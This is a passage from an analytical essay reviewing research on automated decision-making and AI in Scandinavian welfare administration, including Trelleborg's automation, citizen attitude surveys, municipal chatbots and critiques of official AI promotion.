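Kaun interviewed Vinge and two people in Trelleborg, the project leader and a case worker. She also read the court's decision, the union's correspondence, opinion articles, news reports and an evaluation of the project. She did not interview any benefit recipients. Both Trelleborg interviews took place on October 17, 2018, about a year before Ramel's request and Vinge's complaint, so they can't show whether the municipality changed its definition under pressure. Kaun calls the process a negotiation, but she largely had to reconstruct it by comparing the parties' statements.

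Kaun gives good evidence that the definitions conflicted and that at least one, Ramel's, had practical effects. She also argues that the winning definition would affect how much case workers can use their own judgment and how well residents can appeal, but she supports this with reasoning rather than observations.

In *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Henriksen studied a Swedish social service that had introduced decisions by RPA. They found a positive effect on how civil servants used their discretion, mainly in terms of ethical, democratic and professional values. They describe human and software as together forming a "hybrid actor" that redefines the work, which is hard to reconcile with either "decision support" or "robot". They leave long-term effects and the fairness of decisions to future research. Their results suggest that the union's picture of a machine pushing out professional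 judgment is too simple, at least for the staff who remain.

The staff who left might have disagreed. When Kungsbacka, another municipality, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers quit in protest, though some later returned. Kungsbacka had not even automated the final decisions. Its social workers doubted that automation was legal, but they also objected to moving the benefit to the employment department, where they feared that nobody would notice if a claimant's children were in trouble. Svensson's interviews fall somewhere between the two. Case workers told her that they had more time for social work but had to work out again what their basic tasks were. (She did her research in collaboration with Vinge's union.)

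### Copying the model

Trelleborg led a project to export its model to 14 other municipalities and won several innovation prizes. In 2019 Svensson counted 16 of 290 municipalities using RPA for social assistance, 15 of them only to support decisions. Nacka, near Stockholm, had a "robot employee" called Yasmine with 200 rules for social assistance. The idea of a robot colleague evidently spread more easily than the automated decision-making that had made Trelleborg famous. In 2026 Kaun wrote that municipalities all over Sweden used the model, though she does not say how many used it to make decisions.

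Kaun relies on a Danish study by Michael Hockenhull and Marisa Leavitt Cohn to explain how companies contribute to this enthusiasm. They describe how technology firms at conferences and trade shows produce "hot air" and an aura of technological cool, which helps push digital products into the public sector. Kaun did not interview any vendors or consultants for the Trelleborg study. Kaun and Taranu do name some of the firms involved in Swedish automation, including the software makers UiPath and Blue Prism and the consultancies PricewaterhouseCoopers and Boston Consulting Group, so some companies did have a commercial interest in it.

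Their sales talk may not have persuaded anyone in Trelleborg. Much of the promotion came from the public sector itself. Trelleborg advertised its own success, and the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions, which represents the municipalities, coordinated the introduction of automated decision-making. In June 2019 the association asked the government to change the law so that municipalities could let software make the final decision, which they have been allowed to do since July 2022.

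## Promised and delivered automation, from pilots to generative AI, 2022 to 2026

On December 14, 2022, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Kaun gave an online lecture, *Automating Welfare*, for AI Lund, a network at Lund University. The lecture was about "the unfulfilled promises of the fully automated welfare state" and drew on surveys of citizens, interviews with civil servants and developers, and observations at public agencies. Industry and the public sector still presented automation as a revolution, while public debate increasingly focused on bias and lost accountability. One of Kaun's themes was "perpetual emergence", the idea that a technology is always about to arrive.

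She returned to these promises in *The Data Welfare State* (2025), a short book written with Anu Masso of Tallinn University of Technology. They use the title to describe a welfare state whose administration depends on collecting, sorting and automatically processing data. In a conference talk about the book, Masso and Kaun (2025) described how promoters of automation offer it as an answer to tight budgets and a changing population. They contrasted this promise with automation's hidden costs and the difficulties it causes case workers. Ahmad Assem Hemmat, a doctoral student at Mid Sweden University, notes in his *Book review* (2025) that the book credits staff with making automation ordinary, partly through "phatic labour", talk meant to maintain contact with people rather than convey information.

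### What citizens thought

The book also covers citizens' views of ADM, using a survey of 4,501 people aged 18 to 75 that the research company Kantar Sifo carried out in October and November 2021. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) report how respondents reacted to three invented but realistic systems. One sorts job seekers by their answers to 20 questions and gives each group different training and support. Another uses factors such as the parents' drug use, their income and crime in the neighborhood to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home, and a score can trigger a home visit. The third uses facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search, and has a fairly high rate of false alarms.

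Respondents rated three statements about each system, which gave a score from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive).

| Average score | Estonia (1,500 people) | Germany (2,001) | Sweden (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicting harm to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The middle of the scale is 2.5, so people in all three countries leaned slightly against sorting job seekers and mildly in favor of the other two systems. Kaun, Larsson and Masso emphasize the differences between countries and explain them by the type of welfare state. For example, they link the Swedish score on child protection to the country's strong regard for children's rights. But no gap between countries is larger than 0.2 points, and they acknowledge that the effect sizes are small. Swedes' scores for job seekers and for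 children differ by 0.55 points. The purpose of a system therefore seems to have mattered more to people than the country they lived in, though this comparison is rough because the statements varied somewhat between scenarios.

The respondents' support for the official vision was lukewarm. The national AI strategies promised that automation would improve public services in general, whereas the respondents judged it case by case. They were least keen on using it to sort job seekers, which employment services in Denmark and Austria had already tried. Kaun, Larsson and Masso also cite research finding that only a minority of citizens knew that public bodies used ADM. If a shared vision of automated welfare existed in 2021, officials and their suppliers probably shared it more than the population did.

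Among people who found ADM equally suitable in general, those with more trust in the government, parliament, police and courts tended to like the scenarios less, although in Sweden the link was not statistically significant for the job-seeker scenario. This contrasts with the usual account of the Nordic countries, in which trust makes people more willing to hand over data. Because the regression controlled for general views of ADM, it can't show that trusting people were more skeptical overall.

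Only 15 to 17 percent of those invited took part in the survey, which is normal for online panels but could bias the results. The survey ran a year before ChatGPT was released, so it did not measure attitudes to generative AI.

### Conditions for data welfare

Kaun and Masso end their book by arguing that data welfare requires real welfare, a focus on people, and public data infrastructures. Kaun expanded on the last two in a chapter written with Maris Männiste for *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection edited by Vinge and Fjaestad. Kaun and Männiste argue that an agency should start from what people need, rather than buy a tool and then look for problems it might solve. They also argue that public bodies should own and maintain the infrastructure, from the cables to the cloud services, and that Sweden should reconsider how heavily its public sector relies on Microsoft. They note that people can't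 opt out of the welfare state the way they can leave a social media platform they dislike.

These are demands rather than findings. An earlier version appeared in 2021, when Andreassen and colleagues adapted four principles of Nordic media policy into four pillars for a data welfare state: fair and unbiased processing, freedom from commercial logic, attention to people's different needs, and transparency.

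Assem Hemmat thinks the appeal to "real" welfare risks romanticizing the welfare state that existed before these data systems. Some of the frictions that Kaun and Masso blame on data may be old failures of bureaucracy that the new systems have only exposed. Kaun conceded part of this in 2026, when she wrote that human case workers do not always provide the closeness and understanding that people miss in chatbots, and that many people already found the system hard to understand. Neither the survey nor her interviews measure how people fared with the same offices before automation, so they can't show whether service has become worse.

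### The better bureaucrat

Kaun's 2026 essay "AI – den bättre byråkraten?" ("AI, the better bureaucrat?") opens with the 1956 cartoon of an automated administration and moves on to the AI Commission, a Swedish government inquiry. The commission said in its February 2025 roadmap that the AI revolution would be as far-reaching as the railway, electricity and the telephone. Kaun leaves open whether that will come true and asks whether AI would do an official's job better than a human.

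There is a good case that it would, for programs that follow fixed rules. The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early 20th century, considered modern bureaucracy the best form of administration because trained specialists apply known rules regardless of personal ties, status or politics. This protects people from arbitrary decisions. Such an official treats her cousin's application like a stranger's, and a program has no personal ties to influence it. One of the officials Kaun interviewed said, "We should act like robots," meaning that officials should follow the rules and treat everyone the same, without feeling or interpreting.

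Kaun objects that the comparison leaves out the profession, since an official has training, specialist knowledge and professional values to answer to. Weber himself saw that bureaucracies tend to become secretive, and he feared an "iron cage", a society ruled by cold calculation.

Fixed rules can also be bad. Kaun mentions Australia's Robodebt system, which automatically compared people's incomes with their benefit payments and told many of them that they owed the state money. They had no chance to appeal, and a commission later found the system unlawful. Comparing these figures doesn't require machine learning, so the case counts against Kaun's remark that the biggest problems have arisen where agencies brought AI into their internal processes.

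Generative AI, by contrast, uses a model that developers train on large amounts of data to predict the next element in a sequence, such as the next word in a sentence. The user steers it with a written instruction, or prompt. An official who asks such a model whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit gets a probable answer. It may be correct, but the model may not have applied the relevant rule to reach it.

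Kaun calls this new way of working "illusion logic" (*illusionslogik*). It rests on prediction and on users' belief that the machine is intelligent. She bases the idea on *Deceitful Media* (2021) by the media scholar Simone Natale. Natale starts from the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person takes it for a thinking being. As Kaun presents his argument, generative AI imitates human language, users can't quite see how it arrives at its answers, and they credit it with more intelligence than it has. Talk of an AI revolution strengthens this impression. Kaun suspects that generative AI is bringing back the magic that Weber thought modern rationality had taken out of the world.

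She expects this to change what officials know. Drawing on work by the geographer Louise Amoore and colleagues, she describes a shift from knowing a field, such as unemployment insurance, to knowing how to write prompts. The Swedish Public Employment Service introduced a chatbot called Dolly for its own staff in 2025. Since spring that year, British ministries have used one called Redbox to find earlier decisions and documents. In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency introduced a chatbot for federal employees, one of whom seemed unimpressed and compared its writing to an intern's.

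### Two claims in one

Illusion logic combines prediction with belief in an intelligent machine, but an agency can have either without the other. In an example from Kaun's own essay, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used an AI system to give risk scores to applications from parents who had stayed home with a sick child. A high score could mean a longer wait and calls to the parent's employer and preschool. In 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports showed that women, and parents with a foreign background, little education or low income, were more likely to get high scores, although they did not submit false information more often than others.

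The agency stopped using the system in the fall of 2025, just as the privacy regulator was about to examine it, and the regulator dropped the review. The agency said new routines for checking incomes had made the system obsolete. The system made predictions without imitating a human being. It could delay parents' money even though they never conversed with it and had no reason to think it intelligent.

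In Kaun's summary of Natale, a machine's intelligence comes into being only because people believe in it. That does not fit what AI did in mathematics in 2026. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about Claude.

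Natale's defenders could reasonably reply that by illusion he means the impression of a humanlike mind, and that a correct proof does not establish that such a mind exists. But that kind of illusion does not imply that generative AI is less capable than officials think, which is the claim Kaun needs. The proof also does not show that a municipal chatbot can be trusted with a question about rent support, for which no comparable checker exists.

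Kaun also argues that agencies promise better service than their chatbots deliver, a more ordinary claim that doesn't depend on Natale. In her focus groups, people described the stress of having to type quickly and phrase their questions exactly. Some had developed tactics. One pleaded with the chatbot when it failed to answer, and another got angry and used "ugly words". Several felt they were using their own time to help develop an unfinished product, and one remarked that nobody would buy a car from a manufacturer who worked like this. Others considered the chatbots a useful addition.

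The complaints are believable, and Kaun also cites a 2025 report by the Swedish Internet Foundation on people who missed medical care because they found digital booking systems with chatbots too complicated. But she doesn't say when the focus groups met or which chatbots the participants had used. Public chatbots changed a great deal in the early 2020s, so it matters whether the ones people swore at used a language model or a list of ready-made answers.

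### Kringla

Kaun and Männiste's chapter in *Algorithmic Rule* describes Kringla, a chatbot that the municipality of Södertälje, southwest of Stockholm, had in 2025 and presented as AI. The software analyzed the wording of a question and matched it to an answer that municipal staff had written in advance, often with a link to the right web page. It could not answer when someone asked why it was called Kringla. It did not learn from data, and Kaun and Männiste note that by some definitions it was not AI. Vinge, the book's co-editor, was one of Kaun's interviewees in the Trelleborg study, and his union was one of the book's publishers.

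A system like this moves work to the citizen. A case worker can listen to a muddled story and figure out which service the person needs. With Kringla, the citizen has to find the right keyword and know whether the matter belongs to the municipality or to another authority. Residents who write long, polite messages, as they would to a person, are less likely to get a good match.

The staff Kaun and Männiste interviewed emphasized access around the clock. About 30 percent of Kringla's conversations took place outside office hours, but that was only roughly 60 of around 200 a month. The municipality received 1,800 emails and 7,500 phone calls in the same period. It had also expected the chatbot to free up time in its contact center, whose staff took on tasks such as archiving for other departments. Even if every conversation had replaced a phone call, the center's calls would have fallen by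 less than 3 percent.

Chatbots have done better in Norway, where, according to research Kaun and Männiste cite, welfare chatbots handled as many inquiries at busy times as 220 employees could. Södertälje's weak results may be because its chatbot was basic and few residents knew about it. The municipality was planning a campaign to advertise it. Kaun and Männiste suspect that the most important thing the municipality gained from such projects may have been its image as forward-looking.

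If there was an illusion in Södertälje, it came from the municipality's decision to label Kringla "AI", which raised expectations. The software itself could hardly pass for a thinking being.

Assem Hemmat also criticizes *The Data Welfare State* for merging automation, datafication, digitalization and computation as if they were one process. Kaun has a good answer in principle. She and Männiste wrote *Public sector chatbots* (2025), which compares an Estonian and a Swedish chatbot, partly to show that "AI chatbots can be very different things". In her 2026 essay, she also borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about a world in which people have only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. But Hemmat's criticism does apply to that essay where it moves straight from the illusion logic of generative AI to focus groups about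 unnamed chatbots, some of which may have worked like Kringla.

### Pilots, laws and success stories

Assem Hemmat also doubts that a data welfare state exists. Much of the evidence for it comes from pilots and half-finished projects, so he thinks the book's real subject is a "labified" welfare state, one that is always experimenting. Kaun partly anticipated this doubt when she and Löfgren called the data welfare state a "normative ideal" in *From media welfare to data welfare* (2024). Andreassen and colleagues also treated it as something still to be developed. But Kaun and Männiste use it to describe a fundamental transformation of society already under way, so it isn't always clear whether the term means a goal or something that already exists.

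The available counts tend to support him. *The beginning of AI-driven welfare?* (2025) followed 40 AI projects that the Danish government started between 2020 and 2022 to showcase the technology. By 2023 only some were in operation, while several others remained prototypes or partial systems. In Sweden, the national center AI Sweden counted 1,008 AI initiatives in 263 of the 290 municipalities in 2024, but Kaun warns that the figure includes everything from single training sessions to complex systems. Still, "experiment" does not describe every case, because Trelleborg's program has made real decisions since 2017.

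The Danish projects began with a promise and then tried to build something, but in Finland the order was partly reversed. Esko and Koulu (2023), in *Imaginaries of better administration*, studied the drafting of a law to permit ADM in public administration and found four visions in it, of an understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible administration. They conclude that these visions served the authorities' need to legitimize automation already in use, and that the citizens' perspective was missing. Trelleborg's system was also running before the law clearly allowed it. Such visions can't have produced the first systems, but they may help keep them running and make the next ones easier to approve.

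Koulu hopes that the law can slow digitalisation. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, she says that Finland's constitutional tradition, which goes back to the centuries of Swedish rule, may help to challenge "the idea that everything must be digitalised".

Agencies also shape expectations through how they report their results. In *Public Sector Machinewashing*, Molin (2026) examined how a large Swedish government agency presented the benefits of its AI to the rest of the public sector between 2023 and 2025. He found selective storytelling that resembled "machinewashing", a term usually applied to companies that lobby over AI regulation by appealing to ethics and the common good. Because he argues by analogy, his study shows a similar pattern of communication but does not show that the agency meant to mislead anyone. The finding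 is important because the agency was addressing other public bodies, which may have been deciding what to build next. Kaun, following Hockenhull and Cohn, has mostly blamed the technology industry for the "hot air" that reaches public offices, but here a public agency supplied it.
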